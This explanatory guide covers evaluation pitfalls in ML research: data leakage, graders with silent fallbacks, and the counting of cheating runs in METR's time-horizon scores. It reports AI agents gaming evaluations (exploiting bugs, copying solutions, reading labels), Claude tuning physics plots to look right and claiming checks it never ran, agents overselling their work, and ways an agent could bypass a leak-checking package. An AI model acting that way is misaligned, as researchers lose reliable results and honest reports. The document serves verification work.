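Choosing a model by its test score inflates the reported accuracy because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose a team tests ten models on 400 problems, and each model has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score should be about 73.5%. The bias is smaller when the models make the same mistakes.

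Some of the 0.040 in the table reflects finding a better model rather than bias, because Roth's correct version picked one configuration at random. Luck should matter less as the data grow, yet the effect was still 0.039 with 10,000 rows. Picking the best of ten random seeds, where almost any gain is luck, had an effect of 0.059 with 2,000 rows and 0.005 with 10,000, although on fewer datasets. Roth attributes about 90% of the selection effect at ordinary dataset sizes to noise, but that estimate relies on the seed results and is probably too high for choices between different models.

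AlphaLab's traffic campaign also used test data to choose its best model. Its leaderboard ranked experiments by error on the 6,034 test forecasts, so the reported error is the lowest of up to 50. The resulting bias is probably small compared with the 25% improvement, since the two best models differ by only 0.5%.

### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

Language model researchers often write each prompt in several ways so that their results don't depend on one wording. Suppose the team from the hypothetical study wants to predict which problems make a model adopt the user's wrong answer. It writes 1,000 prompts in five wordings each, records whether the model gave in on each of the 5,000 versions, and asks a coding agent to train a classifier on 80% of the data and test it on the rest.

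If the agent shuffles the rows and uses the last 20% as the test set, each of a test row's four other wordings has a probability of about 0.2 of also being in the test set. The probability that all four are there is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so about 99.8% of the test rows have at least one paraphrase in the training data. Only one or two of the 1,000 test rows are about a problem that does not appear in the training data. Even with two wordings per prompt, 80% of the test rows would have a paraphrase in the training data. The classifier can get a high score by recognising each problem and repeating its label, without learning anything that would help with a new problem.

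*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on research into language models and computer security, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered. It also tested the effect of such overlap by fine-tuning models to detect vulnerable code, using training data that included between 0% and 100% of the test set. The F1 score, which combines the share of the model's alarms that are right with the share of vulnerabilities it finds, rose almost linearly with the share of the test set that was leaked. The leaked examples were exact copies, so paraphrases may have a weaker effect.

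The repair is to split the prompts and let all the wordings follow:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
ids = df["prompt_id"].unique()
test_ids = rng.choice(ids, size=len(ids) // 5, replace=False)
in_test = df["prompt_id"].isin(test_ids)
train, test = df[~in_test], df[in_test]
```

Splitting by prompt puts 800 prompts (4,000 rows) in the training set and 200 prompts (1,000 rows) in the test set. If the script sets aside more data to choose settings or decide when to stop training, it has to split that by prompt too. The error bars should be based on a sample size of 200 prompts, not 1,000 rows, because five wordings of one prompt, like five seeds tested on the same problems, are not independent observations.

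Splitting by `prompt_id` works only if every copy of a problem has the same ID. If two people wrote the same problem independently, it has two IDs and can end up in both the training and test sets. Searching for long runs of words shared by training and test prompts finds some of these duplicates, but it misses translations and thorough rewrites. Splitting also has no effect on test questions that were in the web data used to train the language model before the study began.

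### Random labels, and how to draw them

A negative control can expose leakage even when no one knows where it is. The researcher replaces the labels with coin flips and reruns the whole pipeline. No model can predict these labels, so test accuracy should be close to 50%. A clearly higher score means that information about the test labels has reached the model or influenced the choice of model.

*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites a 2006 experiment by Varma and Simon that used this control. They gave 40 samples random labels and estimated the error by cross-validation, which means training on most of the data and testing on the rest in rotation. When they used the same rotation to choose the model's settings, the estimate was between 37.8% and 41.7%, although the true error was 50%. Choosing the settings in a separate rotation within the training data reduced the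 bias to at most 4 percentage points.

With paraphrases, the result of the control depends on how the researcher draws the labels. The obvious way is to flip a coin for every row:

```python
per_row = rng.integers(0, 2, size=len(df))
```

Two wordings of one prompt then have unrelated labels. The classifier can still recognise the problem, but the label it remembers from the training data is useless for the test row. The control gives about 50% and the pipeline appears clean. To expose the leak, all five wordings have to share one coin flip:

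```python
coin = pd.Series(rng.integers(0, 2, size=len(ids)), index=ids)
per_prompt = df["prompt_id"].map(coin)
```

A classifier that remembers every training prompt would get these accuracies:

| | Random label per row | Random label per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Split by row (leaks) | 50% | 99.9% |
| Split by prompt | 50% | 50% |

An agent told to "run a control with shuffled labels" could easily write the first version, so the researcher has to check the line that draws the labels. The control also needs error bars. With the split by prompt, the 200 test prompts give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 55% is not evidence of a leak. Averaging over 20 sets of random labels reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points.

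In forecasting, the same control means replacing the whole series with random noise before the script builds its features. Without leakage, the best forecast is then the mean, and its RMSE equals the standard deviation of the noise. With both leaking features from the constructed example, the error could fall to zero. With `recent` alone, it would fall to 71% of the standard deviation, because half of that feature's variance comes from the value to predict. A 24-hour average that includes the current hour would lower the error by only 2%, which is easy to overlook. The earlier test, which changes future values, identifies the leaking feature however weak the leak is. If the researcher substitutes the noise after the script has built the features, the features have no connection to the new series, so the control passes even when there is a leak.

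A random-label control also misses some leaks. A language model that memorised the test answers from the web will score 50% when the labels are random, even though its score on the real labels is inflated.

### Software that refuses a leaking workflow

The package in Roth's paper on workflows, called `ml` and available for Python and R, stops with an error when a script tries to do certain things in the wrong order. Its `split` function divides a table into training, validation and test rows and records a fingerprint of each part, computed from its contents. The `fit` function trains only on data with such a record and refuses the test rows. A script can call `evaluate` on the validation rows as often as it likes, but `assess`, which scores a model on the test rows, works only once:

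```python
parts = ml.split(df, target="label", seed=1)
model = ml.fit(parts.dev, "label", algorithm="rf", seed=1)
ml.assess(model, test=parts.test)   # returns the final score
ml.assess(model, test=parts.test)   # stops with PartitionError
```

Here `parts.dev` contains the training and validation rows together. The second `assess` call would fail even with a different model, so a script cannot compare ten models on the test data and report the best. The package also blocks training on a table of features that someone selected using all the rows before the split.

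Nobody has yet tested whether the package reduces leakage in practice. Roth, who develops it, proposes a trial comparing students who use `ml` with students who use scikit-learn, the standard Python machine-learning library, and accepts that it might find no difference. The measurements on 2,047 datasets show how much harm the leaks do, but not whether people or agents would use the package properly.

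Roth lists five gaps in the package, one of which would probably have caused it to miss the electricity leak. If a script computes features before it calls `split`, the package cannot detect that a column contains future values. It would also miss the paraphrases. The package has one function that splits by group and another that splits by time, but the script has to call them. Roth acknowledges that ordinary random folds on time-series data will run without an error, because recognising the mistake requires knowledge of the data.

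Two other gaps matter for coding agents. Restarting the program clears the record of which test sets a script has used, and an agent may start a new session for every task. Calling `split` again with a different seed produces a test set that counts as unused, although it contains many rows that earlier models trained on or that come from test sets whose scores the agent has already seen. An agent trying to get past the error message could do either, or switch the checks off with a single setting, so a researcher who relies on the package should search the code and the transcript for repeated splits.

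Other tools look for leakage in finished code. Roth cites an analysis by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban (2024) that follows training and test data through a notebook's operations. On 2,111 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle, 93% of its warnings were correct, but this figure does not measure how many leaks it missed. It can examine ordinary scikit-learn code, which `ml` cannot, but because it analyzes only the code, it will not find that rows 17 and 4,203 are two wordings of one question.

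## Evaluation code: scores that depend on how failures and cheating are counted

Evaluation code has to do something with runs that neither plainly succeeded nor plainly failed, and that choice can move a score more than the model's ability does. METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests what AI models can do, ran into this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in some of the runs. METR calculated its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in three ways:

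| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended.

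### From runs to a time horizon

METR has people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and code marks each run as a success or a failure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes the last step, in which METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the curve is

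p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply it falls. At t = h, p is one half. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the same amount every time t doubles.

A constructed example with two task lengths shows why the horizon is so sensitive. A model solves 18 of 20 one-hour tasks. Of 20 sixteen-hour tasks, it solves 8 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate on the long tasks is 40%. The log-odds of success then fall from 2.20 at one hour to −0.41 at sixteen hours, or 0.65 per doubling of task length, so they reach zero after 3.4 doublings, at about 10 hours.

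| Treatment of the 6 cheating runs | Success on long tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 hours |
| Discarded | 8 of 14 (57%) | 24 hours |
| Successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 91 hours |

The second and third horizons are longer than the longest task, so they come from a part of the curve with no data. If the model had also cheated on two of the tasks it failed, and the code had counted those as successes, the horizon would have been about 1,800 hours.

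### Why METR trusts none of the three figures

Something similar happened with the real data. METR's tasks do not give reliable measurements anywhere near 270 hours. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives 11.3 hours, but METR does not consider that figure robust either.

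Each rule also assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underrate it. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining ones are representative, which they probably aren't, because METR found cheating to be much more common on the hardest tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, its study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI found cheating in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over 8 hours. The true share may be higher because reviewers can count only the cheating they notice.

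METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

Besides cheating, a shortage of hard tasks can make estimates uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that the method needs tasks the model cannot solve to put an upper limit on the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its estimate of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

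The human times depend on a counting rule too. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and ignores those who gave up or got it wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time, which most forecasts use, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. So a questionable rule distorts a trend less than a single score, provided it affects all the models about equally.

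Cheating distorts some models' scores more than others because models cheat at different rates. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% and Grok 78%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a test by the start-up Gray Swan in which the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The two results for Opus 5.5 differ because the tests used different scenarios. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts influences how often models cheat.

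With differences this large, the counting rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 4, while model B solves 50 honestly and cheats on 30. A leads by 60 to 50 if cheating counts as failure, and B leads by 80 to 64 if it counts as success. A team should therefore choose the rule before seeing the scores, and also publish the results under the other rules if they differ much.

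### Submissions that passed the tests but were not usable

Automatic scores can also mislead when nobody cheats. In August 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The projects' maintainers had already done these tasks, taking 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for them that the agent did not see. The agent's submissions passed these tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

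METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and asked whether a maintainer could add each one to the project without substantial further work. None qualified. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, and the reviewers found these faults in them:

| Fault | Submissions with the fault, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of the new code | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 |
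| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 2 |
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it were not the maintainers.

How bad this is depends on the purpose of the code. Both projects have high standards for documentation and formatting, which matter little in a script that one team runs for one study. For such a script, the last row of the table is the most serious, because it shows code that passed the tests but did not do its job. The 11 submissions that failed the tests all had a wrong or missing core function, as did one of the 4 that passed, so 3 of the 15 got it right. The same 15 submissions score 27% by the tests, 20% on core function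 and 0% on readiness to merge.

This sample is very small and the model is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Whether the gap has closed is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that mechanically scored benchmarks still greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task required models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

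In several runs of the 2025 study, the agent cheated by finding the maintainers' finished solution online. METR excluded those runs, whereas under its standard rule for time horizons it would have counted them as failures. Either choice is defensible, but a reader comparing the two kinds of score needs to know about the difference.

### A silent fallback in a grader

METR stated its rules and published the alternatives. In a script that an agent wrote, the rule may be a single line that nobody on the team has read. Suppose a team sends a model 100 prompts and uses a second AI model to judge whether each answer is harmful. The grader should reply with a short piece of structured text, such as `{"harmful": true}`, which the script converts into a verdict:

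```python
def is_harmful(reply):
    try:
        return json.loads(reply)["harmful"]
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The last two lines are a silent fallback. If the grader adds a sentence of explanation before the structured text, the conversion fails and the function records the answer as harmless. In this example the script cannot read 30 of the 100 replies, and 28 of the other 70 mark the answer as harmful. The reported rate depends on what the code does with the 30:

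| Treatment of the 30 unreadable replies | Calculation | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 28 / 70 | 40% |
| Count the answers as harmless | 28 / 100 | 28% |
| Count the answers as harmful | 58 / 100 | 58% |

If all 100 answers had readable verdicts, the rate could have been anywhere from 28% to 58%. In general, if h of n answers have a harmful verdict and m have no readable one, the rate lies between h/n and (h + m)/n. This range is m/n wide, so a larger study with the same share of unreadable replies does not narrow it. With 10,000 answers and 3,000 unreadable replies, the range would still be 30 percentage points wide, although the standard error would be tiny.

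The middle figure, 40%, is right only if the 30 answers are harmful as often as the others. This is doubtful because a grader may refuse to discuss the worst answers or reach its length limit on the longest ones, so most of the unreadable replies could belong to harmful answers.

The fallback can also create a difference between two models. Suppose the grader marks 40% of the readable cases as harmful for both, but 5 of 100 replies are unreadable for the first model and 30 of 100 for the second. The function then returns 38% for the first and 28% for the second. If the second model is the first one after safety training, the team sees a 10-point improvement, perhaps only because the new answer style confused the grader more often.

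### Code that stops at the first surprise

The Matsen laboratory at Fred Hutch addresses this in its coding agent's standing instructions. They forbid silent fallbacks and require code to fail immediately when an expected condition does not hold, with a message that states what failed and what the code expected. For instance, a script that cannot find the model it needs must raise an error that names the model.

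Applied to the grader, the rule gives:

```python
def is_harmful(i, reply):
    verdict = json.loads(reply)["harmful"]
    if not isinstance(verdict, bool):
        raise ValueError(f"Answer {i}: expected true or false, "
                         f"got {verdict!r}")
    return verdict
```

The first line now stops the script if the reply is unreadable or lacks a verdict. The next check is needed because a grader sometimes writes `"false"` in quotation marks, which makes it text. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a script that counts verdicts with `if verdict:` would count a harmless answer as harmful.

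If the script stops after hours of model calls, it can lose their results. Saving every grader reply to a file first and reading the verdicts in a separate step prevents this. Grader models will sometimes produce unreadable replies even if the code is correct. The researcher can then ask the grader again, report the unreadable replies as a separate category, or read the answers themselves. Grading 30 answers by hand is a small job. If 21 of them were harmful, the rate would be 49%, which none of the three automatic treatments would have given.

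An agent may not follow an instruction, especially when it has to fix a crash and can easily do so by putting the fallback back. A researcher can search the code for `except`, `fillna`, `dropna` and `errors="coerce"`, all of which can hide bad values, and for `.get(` with a default value. For example, `json.loads(reply).get("harmful", False)` turns a missing verdict into "harmless" without any `except`. Many matches will be legitimate, but the list is usually short enough to read in full.

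### Checking the grader itself

Code that never hides a failure can still give wrong scores, so the grader needs tests of its own. The cheapest is to count what goes into and comes out of every step. The Matsen laboratory works out from the documentation of a dataset how many records the pipeline should produce, and has the code assert that number. For the example above, the totals should be 100 prompts, 100 answers, 100 grader replies and 100 verdicts. The faulty function passes this test, because it returns a verdict for every reply, readable or not. The script therefore has to count the kinds of verdict separately. Here it stores `True`, `False` or `"unreadable"` for each answer:

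```python
assert sorted(graded_ids) == sorted(prompt_ids)
print(Counter(verdicts))
```

The first line compares the prompts' ID numbers as well as the totals, because a script that loses one answer and grades another twice still has a total of 100. The second would have printed 28 true, 42 false and 30 unreadable. Neither line detects a readable verdict that is wrong.

To find those, a person has to grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then compare. The sample should come from all 100 answers, because a sample from the 70 readable cases would leave out the very answers that cause the trouble. Simple agreement can be misleading if harmful answers are rare. If 5 of 100 answers are harmful, a grader that calls everything harmless agrees with the person on 95% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement a with the agreement e that chance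 alone would produce:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here both a and e are 0.95, so κ is zero.

Counting the grader's two kinds of error separately is more informative. Suppose it recognises 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. For a model with a true rate of harmful answers of 40%, the measured rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%, which is close. For a model with a true rate of 10%, it is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. The measured improvement is therefore 21 points instead of 30, even though the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

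If a person checks a grader's scores on 50 answers and disagrees with none, the grader could still be wrong about 6% of the time. The check also covers only the kind of answer in the sample. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A grader that has proved reliable on arithmetic therefore needs a new check before it judges essays.

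A researcher can also give the grader answers whose quality is known in advance, which amounts to running positive and negative controls on the scoring code:

| Input | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken test environment |
| A right answer in unusual wording | Pass | A grader that compares text and ignores meaning |
| An empty answer or a program that does nothing | Fail | Tests that accept anything, or a default that means "pass" |
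| A confident, well-written wrong answer | Fail | A grader that rewards style |

These inputs should go through the same script as the real answers. Pasting them into a chat with the grader model tests its judgment but skips the code that reads its replies, where the 30 verdicts were lost. These controls tend to be clear-cut, so a grader can pass all of them and still grade borderline answers badly.

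Finally, the researcher should read transcripts, starting with the runs that received the best and worst scores. Cheating inflates results most in the best-scoring runs. The worst-scoring runs often contain faults unrelated to the model's ability, such as a missing file, a time limit that was too short or a correct answer that the grader rejected. Reading these runs helps to find faults, but estimating how common the faults are takes a random sample. If 16% of successful runs on long tasks involve cheating, as in METR's review, a researcher who reads 5 such runs at random and recognises cheating on sight has a 58% chance of finding at least one case. Reading 10 raises the chance to 83%. The researcher should check the commands and their output, because the agent may overstate what it did in its closing summary.

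## A physics paper whose plots the model adjusted to look right

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Harvard physics professor Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a research calculation and the resulting paper. In his account, published on Anthropic's website in March 2026, he says Claude repeatedly claimed to have checked results when it had not, but he still recommends working this way.

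He gave the agent only text prompts. He never edited a file or pasted in his own calculations, though he could paste in calculations that GPT or Gemini had produced from text prompts. He chose the kind of problem he gives second-year graduate students, which he was confident he could solve alone, so that he could check every step.

The problem comes from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide at high energy. Physicists have measured very precisely how often each value occurs, but they can calculate these frequencies only approximately. The usual approximations give nonsense at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder.

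In a simplified formula, a is the strength of the force and L is a logarithm that grows towards the kink. The usual method calculates only the first terms of a series, here 1 − aL². These terms are enough far from the kink, where aL² is small, but where aL² = 2 they give −1, and a share of collisions can't be negative. Physicists solve this by resummation, which adds up the largest terms of the whole series. Here the sum is e^(−aL²), which is 0.14 at the same point.

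Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each draft a plan, and merged the plans into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It saved a summary of each task to a file and read its earlier summaries before going on. The project took over 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and more than 40 hours of computing on a local machine. Claude's progress reports were unreliable from the start. After 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, it announced that it was ready for the second.

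### The errors and what exposed them

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. In one plot, its calculation agreed closely with a simulation of the collisions. Before Schwartz read the draft properly, the equations seemed right to him and the plots matched his expectations.

He asked Claude to check the draft against its own task summaries, and it reported that a formula in the paper was wrong. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". As he kept looking, he found more places where Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. Most of these mistakes were small, and Claude could fix them. After a couple more days, it found no more, even when he asked it to look.

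Agreement between a theory and a simulation is evidence for the theory only if nobody adjusted one to fit the other. Claude had struggled with factors of 2 in the simulation. If a theory curve is half as high as the simulated one, an agent can multiply it by 2, and the plot will look the same whether the factor belongs in the formula or compensates for a mistake elsewhere.

Schwartz asked for a band around the predicted curve to show its uncertainty. The prediction combines a hard part (the collision itself), a jet part (particles that fly off in nearly the same direction) and a soft part (low-energy radiation), and the band had to include the uncertainty of each. Claude judged the hard variations too large and left them out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. If the three uncertainties were 8%, 4% and 3%, and combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, the full band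 would be ±9.4%, but leaving out the hard part would reduce it to ±5%.

This plot was made after Claude had stopped finding errors. Schwartz writes that the plots were "too good", but he does not say how he traced the changes or how long that took. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself. If the script also prints the three uncertainties separately, a researcher can see when a component is missing, which the finished band alone does not show.

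The formula that splits the prediction into hard, jet and soft parts was wrong, and all the later results depended on it. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without modifying it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the mistake immediately. It took him hours to confirm that the jet part was at fault. He then told Claude, in one short prompt, to derive a new jet function from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that followed from it.

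When Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas expanded to the right series, it kept producing documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. Anyone who compared the documents with the paper could have seen this, but a reader who saw only the word "verification" would have been reassured. After Schwartz objected, Claude replied that the document "invents terms not in our paper". He does not report how long he took to discover the problem.

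Claude also could not turn the formulas for a more precise version of the result into working code. It simplified them to resemble formulas from other examples, and discovering this took hours of debugging.

### Limits with known answers

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks were standard in his field. Each one revealed bugs in the equations or the code. He estimates that a student who did not know how to do these checks might need two weeks for each. Claude did each one in about five minutes, but getting the results right took about a week in all.

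One standard check is the fixed-order limit. When the force is weak, the resummed formula must reproduce the first terms of the series, which physicists can calculate directly. For the simplified formula, a few lines of Python with the algebra library SymPy can make the comparison:

```python
import sympy as sp
a, L = sp.symbols("a L", positive=True)
resummed = sp.exp(-a * L**2)
fixed = 1 - a * L**2        # from a separate calculation
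first_terms = sp.series(resummed, a, 0, 2).removeO()
print(sp.expand(first_terms - fixed))
```

The code should print 0. To check that the test can fail, a researcher can change the exponent to −2aL², and the code then prints −aL². The value of `fixed` has to come from somewhere other than the formula under test, such as a published calculation. If the agent supplies both sides, it can make them agree, as Claude could have done with its invented coefficients.

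Checking the weak-force limit does not test terms that are negligible there. The incorrect formula 1/(1 + aL²) would pass because its series also begins with 1 − aL², but at aL² = 2 it gives 0.33, while the correct formula gives 0.14. Also checking the next term of the series would distinguish them, since that term is a²L⁴ in the incorrect formula and a²L⁴/2 in the correct one.

A formula can also pass a check because of how it is written. In the simplified code, Claude had calculated the result as the fixed-order part times a correction factor. Setting the factor to 1 gives back the fixed-order part, whatever it contains, so the comparison had to succeed. Claude acknowledged this only after the hours of debugging.

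### Invariance and derivation from the beginning

The prediction must also be invariant under the renormalisation group. Each of its three parts depends on an energy scale that the physicist chooses freely. The measured result cannot depend on that choice, so the changes in the three parts must cancel. If doubling the scale multiplies the hard part by 1.10 and the jet part by 0.95, the soft part must be multiplied by 1/(1.10 × 0.95), or about 0.957. A jet part copied from another system would probably break this rule.

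The check misses a wrong constant, because a constant does not change with the scale. If Claude forgot a factor of 2 in the soft part, the cancellation would still be perfect. The check is also worthless if the agent used the rule to get one of the numbers. In one of Claude's verification documents, the coefficients were "constructed to satisfy" the standard consistency condition, so they could not have violated it.

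Rederiving a result can expose copying errors. The draft stated without derivation that soft radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to its energy. Schwartz told Claude to derive the result from scratch, and it found an increase of (3/2)k², where k is the radiation's momentum out of the plane of the other particles. Doubling the momentum therefore quadruples the increase, whereas the draft implied that it would only double.

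A new derivation is less useful if the agent knows what the researcher expects. Schwartz found that when he forced Claude to think hard about something, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, even without justification. *Chasing the Public Score* found related behaviour in coding tasks. Users kept pressing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a score on a file whose correct labels the agents could read. On a simple classification task, both models used the labels to raise the score within 10 rounds.

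*Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* describes an agent that had to build a software library. Without access to the scoring test, the agent delivered an unfinished library. With access, it scored almost perfectly, but the score came from a demo that contained the tested behaviour, and the library was unused or missing. How common this is among other agents is unknown, but a researcher who knows the answer in a limiting case should keep it out of the prompt and the project folder until the agent has committed to a result.

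### When three models agree

Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper needed, then had GPT and Gemini check it. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which Claude then used. He considers agreement among all three a good indication that a result is correct.

He still found a few terms that all three had missed, and he names one cause. Integrals in this theory are often infinite. Physicists write the infinity as 1/ε, where ε tends to zero, and subtract it. The 1/ε appears in the combination 1/ε − γ + ln 4π, where γ is about 0.577. The usual convention, MS-bar, subtracts all three terms, while an older one subtracts only 1/ε. None of the models seemed to know how to apply MS-bar correctly, and they could not get rid of a leftover ln 4π, which is about 2.53.

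Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a calculation has 100 terms and each of three models misses 10. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given term is 0.1³ = 0.001, so all three would miss the same term in about one in ten such calculations. If 4 of each model's 10 mistakes come from a convention that all three misapply, they will all miss those 4 terms every time. A fourth model that misapplies the same convention would miss them too.

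GPT and Gemini also started from Claude's written calculation, so a convincing wrong step could mislead them too. Having each model do the calculation independently gives better evidence, although the models could still share a misunderstanding. Someone still has to compare the result with a source that states its conventions, or know the subject well enough to notice a stray constant.

### Schwartz's verdict

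The final plot looks similar to the faked one, but Schwartz can confirm after many cross-checks that it is correct. The paper came out on January 5, 2026. He calls the paper a valuable contribution, with a new theorem about how such predictions split into parts and new predictions that experiments can test. Other physicists are using it, and some are working on a follow-up project that compares it with experimental data.

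He estimates that the same work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. It took two weeks, roughly 6 to 11 times faster than his estimate for working alone, and he describes the speedup as tenfold. He thinks Claude performed at the level of a second-year graduate student, and he now uses language models in all his research. He praises its tireless iteration, its algebra and the working code it wrote in three languages.

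The speed estimate is his own and covers one problem, which he chose because he could have solved it himself. He found his expertise essential for judging Claude's accuracy. A less experienced researcher might have accepted the formula from the wrong system, since it looked natural even to him.

His written instructions told the agent not to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes" or "for consistency", and to show the calculation or say "I don't know" instead. He reports that such instructions help a little, but not enough. He also recommends asking the agent to check again until it finds nothing new. That is worth doing, but the faked uncertainty band appeared after Claude's checks had already stopped finding anything new.

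### How often agents oversell their work

We can't tell from one physicist's project how common such claims are. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems, measured this in real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its own staff's work. Transluce defined overselling as communication that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is materially better, more complete or more verified than the evidence in the transcript supports. This includes claiming certainty about something the agent never tested, leaving errors out of its summary, and claiming work it never did.

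| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Sessions with overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Severe cases were blatant or had serious consequences. In one, an agent had to interview a user about decisions for a software project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all 16 times. The agent made up an answer each time, saved the decisions to a file for other agents to follow and presented them to the user, who asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, an agent listed a link in a website's menu under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login.

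Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts. Transluce had Claude Fable turn a description of overselling and some annotated examples into detailed instructions for the judge, which Transluce's staff reviewed and rewrote where necessary. The staff tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had marked as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of hand-made labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it, and the staff used the disagreements to improve the instructions.

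The judge is a weak point, especially for the milder cases, which no second model challenged. Transluce reports no accuracy figure for it. If the judge recognised 80% of real overselling and wrongly flagged 5% of honest sessions, a measured rate of 34.7% would mean a true rate of about 40%, while a measured rate of 5.7% would mean about 1%. The lower figure is much more sensitive to false alarms than the higher one.

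The 34.7% is the share of sessions with at least one misleading claim, so the share of claims that are misleading could be much lower. The judge counts a session even if the claim is about something minor or the agent corrects it later. If an agent makes 20 claims in a session and each has a 2% chance of being misleading, 33% of sessions will contain at least one. The rate per session matters to a researcher who relies on every claim in a long session, but someone who needs only one of the claims should care more about the rate per claim, which the study did not measure.

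Other choices lower the count. The judge has to find the evidence in the transcript, and Transluce found it hard to catch an agent that misleads by omission. Transluce also did not count claims that the agent lacked the knowledge to report accurately. Schwartz's wrong central formula might not count, since Claude may have believed it. These rates don't measure how often the code is faulty, because an agent can oversell a correct result or honestly report a wrong one.

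The two sets of sessions came from different users and projects, and Transluce does not explain the sixfold gap between them. It also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different selection of tasks. In SWE-chat, Opus 4.5, the model Schwartz used, oversold in 34.3% of 166 sessions. Opus 4.7 oversold in 8 of 46 sessions (17.4%), a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%.

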